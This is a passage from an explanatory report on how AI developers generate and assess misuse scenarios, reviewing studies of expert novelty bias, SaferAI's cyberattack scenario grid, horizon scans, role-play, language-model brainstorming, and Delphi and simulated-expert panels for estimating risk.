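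### Marking down the unfamiliar

Experts can rate an idea lower because it is new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a grant competition for research on hormonal disease at an American medical school. They had 142 researchers score 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for their impact on patients, care or research. Each researcher scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who wrote them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in a database of some 21 million medical articles.

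The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. The 2.67-point estimate comes from only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because Boudreau and colleagues had the necessary data only for authors at the host university. It also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty. The researchers also could not rule out that highly novel research really is worse on average.

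Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence that specialists are harsh on their own field, because they assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than those furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. If so, a specialist in bank fraud might mark down fraud scenarios while passing weaker ones about hacking. A developer that gave each scenario to the relevant specialist might also end up comparing how harsh its judges are.

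*The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) examined how a judge's state of mind affects their view of creative ideas. In one experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot. Students who had argued for one solution rated the idea less creative than the others did (5.06 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale). They also associated creativity with unpleasant words more readily in a timed word-sorting test. The researchers found a similar association in an experiment with 73 people, some of whom were uncertain whether they would win money in a lottery. Both experiments were small, and the students rated creativity rather than likelihood. Still, the results suggest that asking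 a panel for the single most likely scenario could make it less receptive to unfamiliar ones.

The grant study is also only indirect evidence about plausibility, because its evaluators scored impact. In a summary of an earlier version, Boudreau and colleagues reported that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the novelty penalty. A panel that judges only plausibility might therefore penalise novelty less than the grant evaluators did.

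Suppose such a panel compares two entries. One describes a familiar scam in seven steps, carried out by a man with gambling debts. The other describes, in one sentence, a misuse that nobody on the panel has come across. The panel will probably rate the first higher. This is partly justified, because the longer entry gives the panel more information to judge and unfamiliar misuses do tend to be rarer. But if the developer reads the ratings as probabilities, the panel has raised the scam's rating for details that can only make it less likely, and lowered the other entry's rating for being new, which is what the developer asked for. A contributor with a new idea therefore has good reason to add a motive and several more steps, because the panel may then take the idea more seriously even though the exact events it describes have become less likely.

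## Which methods widen the range of scenarios and keep them realistic?

People who invent scenarios unaided tend to return to familiar themes, and people who judge scenarios can be too hard on unfamiliar ones. A developer can counteract both habits by changing how it produces scenarios. It can combine attackers and targets mechanically, have a panel score scenarios privately over several rounds, have people act out an attack as attackers and defenders, or ask language models for ideas.

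### Crossing actors, targets and types of attack

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied the mechanical approach to cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). It takes each list from an existing classification where possible, so that other analysts can repeat the exercise. The actors range from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, the targets are sectors of critical national infrastructure such as healthcare, and the vectors come from research on real attempts to use AI in attacks. Crossing the lists gives 560 combinations, which is consistent with five levels of actor, sixteen sectors and seven vectors.

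A grid like this makes analysts consider combinations they would otherwise overlook. Someone who has spent a career protecting banks has to think about water utilities too. But nobody can study 560 scenarios in detail, and many of them make little sense, so the analysts have to narrow the list. Murray and colleagues favor scenarios that have been common in the past and remove unrealistic ones. To keep some variety, they also include "a few novel aspects" and ask which attacks language models might make possible for the first time.

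The same group applied the method in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the sectors into four types of target, worked out a fuller list of vectors with cybersecurity experts, and ended with nine scenarios. They name four rules for pruning, none of which favours new scenarios: favour attacks that have been prevalent, remove unrealistic ones, remove those in which AI would make a negligible difference, and remove near-duplicates.

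The nine scenarios cover every level of actor but omit one of the four types of target, transport and emergency services. Six are aimed at organisations with money or valuable data, two at critical infrastructure and one at secrets of interest to states. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, so the nine contain seven distinct kinds of attack.

The preference for prevalent attacks makes tail scenarios, which have little or no history, less likely to be selected, along with anything that a new model has only just made possible. Under the realism rule, Murray and colleagues remove attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't carry them out, but whether AI will change that is one of the things a developer most needs to know. The paired scenarios cover whether AI helps an attacker reach larger and better-defended victims, but they keep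 the attacker's skill fixed, so they don't cover whether AI could let a weaker attacker do what now takes a stronger one.

The grid leaves out other scenarios entirely. It covers sectors of national infrastructure, so it has no obvious place for a swindler who clones a private person's voice to deceive their relatives. The group also measured harm only in dollars, for simplicity, though it acknowledged that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths.

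These choices suit SaferAI's purpose, which was to put numbers on a representative set of attacks. Each scenario needed a detailed model and an expert's review, so even nine took a lot of work. A developer looking for new scenarios, however, may find the discarded combinations more interesting than the ones that were kept. At two minutes each, one person could write a sentence about each of the 560 combinations in under 19 hours. If the developer also records why it rejects a combination, it can reconsider those it judged too difficult for the attacker whenever a more capable model comes out.

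### Horizon scanning

A grid contains only the categories that somebody put into it. A horizon scan starts from what people have noticed in their own fields, and searches for early signs of developments that could become important. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, ran one with 27 people from Britain and the United States who worked in research, industry, security and policy. It went as follows:

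1. Each member submitted two to five issues, after asking colleagues for suggestions. The organisers merged duplicates and removed the names, which left 70 issues.
2. Members scored every issue on their own, from 1 to 1,000, and marked whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers ranked the issues by average score. Before they cut the list, members could save any issue that was about to go. They saved two, and a third came back later. The shortlist had 34 issues.
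4. Two or three members looked into each shortlisted issue. They were generally not experts in it and had not submitted it.
5. The panel met to discuss the issues one by one, and members then scored them again in private. The 20 highest-scoring issues, after a few last adjustments, made up the published list.

The repeated anonymous scoring comes from the Delphi method. The rescue in the third step protects unusual ideas, because a single member can keep an issue that would have been removed based on its average score. The fourth step tests realism, since people with no stake in the issue have to find evidence for it.

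Members score in different ways, so the organisers converted each score into a Z score by subtracting that member's mean and dividing by that member's standard deviation. Suppose a generous member with a mean of 700 gives an issue 800, and a strict member with a mean of 200 gives it 400. If both have a standard deviation of 100, their Z scores are 1 and 2, so the strict member's 400 is the stronger endorsement, which an average of the raw scores would hide.

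In any list of scenarios, broad issues typically score higher than specific ones because they cover more, but they are usually well known already and too vague to act on. To avoid this, the organisers of the scan by Wintle and colleagues showed members one topic described at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level. In a scan for misuse, "fraud with AI" would be too broad and a false claim against one shop too narrow. Refund claims that use fake photos would be about right.

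The procedure's weakness is that members gave one score for plausibility, novelty and impact combined. A familiar danger with terrible consequences and an unheard-of one with mild consequences could both receive 600, and nobody could tell from the score which was which. The separate question about whether members had heard of an issue is more useful, and the organisers used the answers to prompt discussion. However, it measures what the panel knows, and a developer can check whether a scenario is already on its own list.

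In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from 13 countries, asking for issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact" and receiving 83. The main text describes the score as a reflection of likelihood, impact and novelty, but the abstract replaces likelihood with plausibility. Since a plausible scenario can still be very improbable, a high score in such a scan does not necessarily mean a high probability. The final 20 issues included malicious uses of neurochemicals. About a third of the panel had left by the second round, as a reviewer of the article pointed out, so the final ranking represents the views of those who stayed.

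There is little evidence on how such lists turn out. Wintle and colleagues mention that a 2013 conservation scan flagged gene editing as a way to control invasive species and disease carriers, and that work on this then advanced rapidly. They do not claim that the scan caused the advance, and one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy. William Sutherland, who had helped develop the procedure, later led a more systematic check, *Ten Years On* (2019), which revisited all 15 topics from the first global conservation scan. Microplastic pollution and synthetic meat had become prominent by then. The scan had also listed stratospheric aerosols as a possible way to cool the planet, but nobody had yet used them on a large scale.

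Calculating a hit rate from such a review would be a mistake, because the topics came without probabilities and no agreed event would settle whether one had materialised. Microplastics, for example, were already in the sea in 2009, and it was public attention to them that grew. Following up the chosen topics also can't show what the panel missed. To find that out, someone would have to list the decade's most important developments and check how many the panel had submitted, including any topics it later voted out.

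Some reports called horizon scans don't follow this procedure. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* draws on published studies and on interviews and other contact with 21 experts on AI and biology, and describes no rounds of scoring. This method is quicker, and Teran does record several points on which the experts disagreed. But an expert with an unusual worry can't vote for it or restore it if it is dropped, so whether it appears depends on Teran.

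### Taking the adversary's part

Members of a horizon scan watch developments from the outside, while OpenAI's contest asked entrants to imagine being the attacker. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, call this role thinking. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they tested whether it helps people predict what the parties to a conflict will decide.

Green and Armstrong tested role thinking on nine real conflicts, including a pay dispute with nurses and an occupation of a museum by artists. Participants thought about how each party would see the situation and then predicted the decision. Guessing at random among the possible decisions would have been right 28% of the time. Students of organisational behaviour were right 33% of the time, and postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31%.

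Acting the conflict out worked much better. In what Green and Armstrong call simulated interaction, students played the people involved and interacted until they reached a decision. Their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time, even though the students were novices. The method probably worked better because each party's decision depends on how the others respond, and one person thinking alone can't follow many rounds of responses. For example, a swindler may plan for a trusting victim but then have to deal with a suspicious bank clerk.

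This striking result comes from only nine conflicts. The difference between 33% and 60% amounts to about two and a half conflicts, so a few that happened to suit the method could account for much of it. Having hundreds of predictions doesn't solve this, because predictions about the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together. Green and Armstrong also chose the conflicts themselves and had promoted simulated interaction for years.

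The experiments also differ from misuse in important ways. In a pay dispute, the parties are known and have to deal with each other, but many fraudsters never meet their victims, and a developer may not know who the attackers are or what they want. Students playing criminals lack criminals' skills and don't risk prison. Participants also chose from a set of possible decisions, so the experiments tested whether they could pick the right one, not whether they could think of something new.

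In OpenAI's contest, role thinking may therefore still have helped entrants come up with ideas, but their views on what an attacker would really do deserve little trust. Acting out roles seems better suited to testing a scenario that someone has already written. One person could play the swindler while others play the victim, the bank and the developer's staff who look for abuse. If the bank's first question ends the fraud, the scenario was less realistic than it looked. If the swindler gets round the question by changing the plan, the new plan is another scenario, possibly one that nobody had written down. Green and Armstrong did not study this use, so it is unclear whether it would find more misuses than an ordinary discussion.

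### Asking language models

Language models can fill in a grid far faster than people can. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of jobs. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for up to five ways that using an AI agent for each task could go wrong. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task.

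To check the scenarios, 45 workers in ten jobs each rated ten about their own job. A second model, from Google, rated the full set. All ratings were out of 5.

| Quality | Workers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The workers and the model both rated the scenarios as plausible, but their ratings of novelty differed widely. Part of the gap may arise because the workers saw only a sample from ten jobs. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model recognised patterns from its vast training text. This makes sense, because a nurse may never have read about a risk that researchers have covered at length. A developer's safety staff have read that research, so the model's low novelty ratings are probably the better guide to how new the scenarios would seem to them. Neither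 set of ratings replaces comparing the scenarios with the developer's list.

Models also repeat themselves. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports a loss of variety when ChatGPT is used to brainstorm, and tests on AI risks point the same way. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), six simulated participants, each with a different attitude from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked through the consequences of an AI product, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on for three rounds. The procedure was run 30 times. The number of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, and the mix of topics hardly changed from one run to the next, with an average similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

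The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares only the shares of six broad categories, such as social and legal risks. Two runs could contain quite different social risks and still look alike. The levelling-off is stronger evidence, because by Kornish and Ulrich's logic a source that has stopped producing new ideas is nearly exhausted. Changing the model may not be enough. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than the smaller model that Fröhling and colleagues chose, but almost no environmental effects appeared in the output of any of the three models they compared. People in the surveys of the public left them out too. Newer models may do better.

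The simulated participants did add large-scale risks. Specialists rated 93% of their risks as systemic, meaning that the harm would spread widely through society. Human experts who did the same exercise identified fewer and less systemic risks, but other experts judged those risks more likely. One of the model's risks for a chatbot companion was "widespread social unrest and instability". It is hard to see what a developer would test for based on that, whereas a narrower harm that an expert has foreseen can lead to a specific safeguard.

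One proposed way to make scenarios less alike is to vary the simulated participants and whose ideas each one sees. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) started with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and had a model suggest more people with a stake in a chatbot companion. Each simulated person then proposed risks after seeing those from the people linked to them in a network. In the version that produced the most novel risks, the researchers prioritized risks from people who connected otherwise separate groups, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

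Five outside experts separately rated plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability, uniqueness (whether a risk was specific to this kind of product) and novelty (whether it was not obvious). On a five-point scale, a single model scored 2.32 for novelty, a group of simulated people without a designed network 2.98, and the best network 3.48. Average scores for the other qualities also rose, at 3.29, 3.72 and 3.99 respectively.

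Raters scored novelty and likelihood separately, and across all the risks the two had only a marginal negative correlation. The raters did not think less obvious risks were much less likely, which is encouraging for a developer that wants scenarios that are both new and likely. Likelihood correlated with plausibility more strongly than most pairs of qualities did, as one would expect. However, the ratings are opinions about one product, and nobody has compared them with what happened later.

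Zhou and colleagues also scored the systems only on output that matched one of 244 risks they had collected from 45 people who work on or study AI. This left out any risk that only the models had thought of, although those are the ones a developer would most like to know about. The scores therefore show which system reproduced the less obvious human ideas. One risk with the top novelty score was that users become unhealthily reliant on the chatbot, which the researchers note is a harm already documented in the literature. People also contributed risks that the systems missed, as 136 of the 244 human risks (56%) had no counterpart in any system's output.

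Zhou and colleagues then used the risks named by the models to start human discussions. They gave six teams of young chatbot users a list of risks from the network and five teams a list from the human workshops. The teams with the network's list named 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference was in the second and third rounds of knock-on effects. Naming more knock-on effects widens the range of scenarios, but each round adds another step that has to happen, and nobody rated how likely the teams' risks were.

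For misuse, the largest gap in this work is that the scenarios include hardly anyone with bad intentions. The five starting roles in the network study did not include a criminal, and the model was asked to suggest people whom the chatbot affects or who influence it. In the sample lists that Zhou and colleagues published, the human workshops mentioned hackers and scams, while the risks from the network were mostly chatbot failures or effects on users. Teams that started from the human list also named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 per team against 1.0), the only category in which they were ahead.

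The job-task study has the same gap. La Malfa and colleagues sorted their scenarios into 15 categories, but none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks. That category exists only because the researchers had added 222 reports of real incidents and 11 failures from a test of AI agents. The gap is probably due more to the prompt than to the model, since the prompt asked how an agent could go wrong at a task, not what a person with a grudge or a debt might do with it. A developer could fix this by giving the model an actor and a target from a grid like SaferAI's and asking for the motive and the harm. It would still be sensible to compare the results with a few hundred incident reports to find categories the model missed.

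## What does a Delphi study do to experts' judgements?

A developer that has gathered a few hundred scenarios still needs people to judge them. A Delphi study lets experts learn from one another without meeting, which is useful because the most talkative person in a meeting often sways the rest, whether or not that person knows the most. Panel members answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own.

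### How the method works

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, and was used early on to study an attack by an adversary. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further rounds the range was 167 to 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the panel had moved closer to the truth. The study stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the method's purpose, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, as obtaining the most reliable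 consensus of a group of experts.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure roughly as follows:

1. Members name the issues they think matter, and the organiser merges these into a questionnaire.
2. Each member answers the questionnaire alone, with numbers.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. Members in those outer quarters may have to explain themselves.
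4. Members answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable.
5. The organiser takes the mean or median of the last answers as the panel's judgement.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matched each feature of a Delphi study to a fault of meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback removes talk that serves individual or group interests instead of helping to solve the problem. Calculating the result instead of negotiating it reduces the pressure to conform, because members can still disagree at the end and every answer counts towards the result.

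Dalkey also argued for using the median because it is at least as close to the truth as half the panel members are, and usually closer than more than half. If the true value lies above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and they make up about half the panel. This holds before anyone sees feedback, so the test of a Delphi study is whether the later rounds improve on the first.

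### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that adds discussion. Experts study the question and estimate alone, discuss their estimates, and then estimate again in private. The organiser combines the second set of estimates. Discussion can reveal that two people have read a question differently, which a table of medians may not. But it also gives eloquent members back some of their influence. Rowe and Wright found mixed results in earlier trials comparing Delphi with a similar procedure that included discussion, and no compelling evidence that discussion made the estimates more accurate.

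Under the protocol, experts answer four questions about each quantity. The answers below are invented to show how an expert might estimate what share of refund claims with fake photos will succeed.

| Question | Example | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible value? | 5% | Thinking only of reasons why the figure could be high |
| What is the highest plausible value? | 40% | Thinking only of reasons why the figure could be low |
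| What is your best guess? | 15% | Treating the middle of the range as the expert's opinion |
| How confident are you that the truth lies in your range? | 70% | Ranges that are too narrow for the certainty claimed |

The order matters because people who state a middle value first tend to set the limits too close to it. SaferAI used the protocol for its cyberattack scenarios, but its account lists the best guess first. If the experts answered in that order, their ranges may have been too narrow.

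The fourth question lets experts choose their confidence level. The usual alternative is to ask for a range that they are 90% certain contains the truth, but people typically give one that is too narrow. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues say that the four questions reduce overconfidence, citing earlier work on the protocol. An analyst also needs the fourth answer to interpret the range, because 5% to 40% means something different at 70% confidence than at 95%.

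An expert's best guess can understate a risk because it tends to be the value they think most likely, which is below the average when a few possible outcomes are very large. For quantities such as the number of attacks, SaferAI calculated the average as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If a criminal group will make at least 1 attack, most likely 2 and at most 30, the average is 6.5, more than three times the best guess.

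### Does it make estimates more accurate?

Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968 on students, with questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make an informed guess. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, individual answers moved much closer together and, more often than not, the group's median became slightly more accurate.

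In one of these experiments, groups that used questionnaires were more accurate than groups that talked face to face on 13 of 20 questions. If the two methods were equally good, one would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Dalkey also reported a clearer result from Campbell, whose students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 of them and the ordinary forecasts for 2.

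Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the published trials in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels did better than the plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

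Of the twelve studies that found gains in accuracy over the rounds, only five reported significant ones, according to Rowe and Wright's later chapter, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the others, the gains were uneven, not statistically significant, or limited to certain conditions. In one study, panels became better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would happen, and the main question about a misuse scenario is usually whether it will happen. In another, panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. This is a reason to let experts skip questions outside their field, such as questions about biology for a fraud investigator.

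Most of the trials used students and simplified versions of the method, and many asked about facts instead of future events. A further trial, *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), also used ten factual questions, and its authors cautioned that findings about group performance generally depend on the task.

Sackman (1974) was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, calling conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Most of the trials that Rowe and Wright counted came later and give some support for the method. Based on those trials, a developer can reasonably expect Delphi to give a modest improvement over averaging separate estimates, and probably a larger one over a meeting. The trials offer little guidance on rare attacks, because researchers can score a panel only on questions with known answers.

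### When agreement hides a tail scenario

Panels nearly always converge. This may be because members learn something from the others' arguments, or because they don't want to be far from the majority. Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to disagree, but the summary still shows every member how far they are from the median.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright separated the effect of seeing the group's averages from the effect of seeing other people's reasons. Some participants answered again without feedback, some first saw the averages, and some first saw the reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their accuracy improved most. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to bring forecasts closer to the truth. In some earlier studies, panels that saw little more than averages did no better than people who answered twice without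 feedback, or did worse.

Pressure towards the middle does most damage when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose nine experts estimate the probability of a banking crisis set off by fake reports. Eight answer 1%, and the ninth, who once worked on bank runs, answers 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 4.2%. If the ninth sees the summary, loses confidence and changes the answer to 5%, the mean falls to 1.4%, although nobody has learned anything about banks. The ninth expert may be wrong, and a good argument from the others would justify the same change. Readers can't tell from the final numbers alone whether the expert was persuaded by an argument or just lost confidence.

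Keeping only items that reach consensus makes this worse. Suppose 20 members rate how serious a scenario is from 1 (trivial) to 5 (extremely serious), and the organiser keeps an item if at least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median. If 17 members choose 1 and three choose 5, the organiser drops the item. If two of the three then give in and choose 1, the organiser keeps it, but the developer ignores it because its median rating is 1. Either way, the developer does not act on a scenario that three members originally thought extremely serious.

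Organisers can avoid this in several ways. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting anonymous reasons from the whole panel, partly because people can give the same number for different reasons. In the original procedure, described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), organisers invited members whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate them. That gives unusual views a hearing, but it also makes them more work to hold than ordinary ones. Rowe and Wright also advise stopping when answers are stable, even if they are still far apart, and call it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement.

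Other variants do not aim for consensus. In a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the organiser looks for the strongest opposing arguments. An organiser can also let a single member keep an item that the group would otherwise drop, as in the horizon scan of biological engineering. Another option is to report a minority's estimate and reasons beside the median.

A developer should keep the first-round answers, whichever variant it chooses. In Dalkey's experiments, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its first answers. A wide spread is therefore a sign that the panel may be far off, and a developer that sees only the final round would miss it. The spread is a rough guide, since its correlation with error on individual questions was only 0.26.

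### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far. The team, from the University of Queensland and MIT, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in September, October and November 2025; 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and read the written reasons for them.

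The panel rated 24 categories of risk from an existing classification. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, places three of these under malicious actors and misuse: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and manipulation. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

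Each expert did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks and one in which they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
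| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with practical measures, it was at least 5% for all of them.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also warn against using them to infer the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be about 85%, but nobody asked the panel to endorse that figure. The risks are probably correlated, which would lower the combined chance. Splitting AI risk into 24 named parts may also have inflated the individual figures.

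The averages hide much disagreement. An average of 20% could mean that everybody answered 20%, or that a quarter of the experts answered 65% and the rest 5%. For cyberattacks and weapons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but this shows how much the average might vary with a different panel of similar people, not how far it might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. To their credit, they applied no consensus rule to severity and published the average distribution over all five levels. They did apply a strict rule to a separate question about how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

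The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap in the scale between "severe" and "catastrophic". The categories were so broad that one covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a lone attacker who uses an ordinary AI tool. Two experts who gave the same number may therefore have had different events in mind, and a developer could not tell from the 21% which of the two to test for. Every expert received feedback, so the study cannot show whether the feedback improved the estimates.

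### Nine experts and one attack

SaferAI's panel was much smaller and its questions much narrower. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, in which criminals use AI in ransomware attacks on small companies. Its model had ten parameters, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack. The experts estimated how each parameter would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given test task but nothing harder. There were five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason. To save effort, SaferAI left out probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI. The experts answered privately, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier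 forecasting tournaments), then answered again.

The experts differed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also varied more for more capable AI systems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, which Murray and colleagues suspect was an oversight.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average, as one might expect from people who know that their peers disagree. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert is not allowing for the possibility of being wrong, but an expert with rare knowledge may be right to hold an unusual view with confidence.

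SaferAI combined the experts' answers in a way that preserves dissent. In each run of its simulation, it picked one expert at random and used only that person's estimates for the whole scenario. After many runs, each expert accounted for about a ninth of the results, however unusual their views. The average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses, so a minority of very high values, which the median would have hidden, had pulled it up.

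The nine experts influenced one another. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that, by one measure, the spread of their estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. Their estimates moved towards the panel's average, but their written reasons seldom mentioned it. An organiser who asks for reasons may therefore still not learn why people changed their minds.

Neither study looked for new scenarios. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from earlier work, and SaferAI chose the ransomware scenario before the panel began. An expert worried about some other misuse could not rate it. The classical Delphi method would have let them propose it, because it begins with an open round in which members suggest the issues. Experimental studies almost always leave that round out, according to Rowe and Wright, so its value is largely untested. A developer could restore it by asking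 members for missing scenarios before anyone rates the list.

### Panels of language models

A human panel can take months, and its estimates may soon be out of date. In Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi, a language model plays every expert, each with a different professional background, and writes the summary between rounds. The developer can repeat the exercise whenever it has new evidence.

They tested the simulated experts on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the model the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98. Estimates can correlate perfectly with the true values and still all be too high, but the errors here were also small, averaging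 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

These tests used a single round of five simulated experts, so they do not show that repeated rounds help. Much of the accuracy came from knowing which agent was which. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so they were too narrow if read as near-certain limits.

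Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones, using two rounds. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with AI of various abilities. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from that same panel by 12.8.

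On the questions that SaferAI's nine experts had answered, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the number of attackers and attacks. SaferAI's own simulated experts had shown a similar pattern, with estimates of quantities up to 70% below the human ones. On a question about ransom size, most of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts wrongly started from $165,000. They had multiplied the briefing's typical payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasons, and when they reran the question with new wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Correcting a question this way would be much harder with nine busy people.

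Agreement with human experts is weak evidence about tail scenarios, because the experts may be wrong too. The benchmark results don't settle the question either, because a success rate sums up many attempts at known tasks and the model could see how similar agents had done, while an unprecedented misuse has no such record. Even on one of the benchmarks, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent was better than every agent the model had seen. In a third comparison, on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, simulated and human panels also diverged over longer periods. Later models may extrapolate better, but nobody can confirm that for an event that has never happened.

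Simulated panels also converge more than their evidence warrants. On SaferAI's questions, experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. When different models simulated the same expert, their answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and by 4.4 afterwards. Five experts simulated by one model will soon agree whether or not they are right, so a developer that wants to know how uncertain such an estimate is should run the panel on several models and compare their first-round answers.

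## How does weighting experts by measured accuracy work, and does it help?

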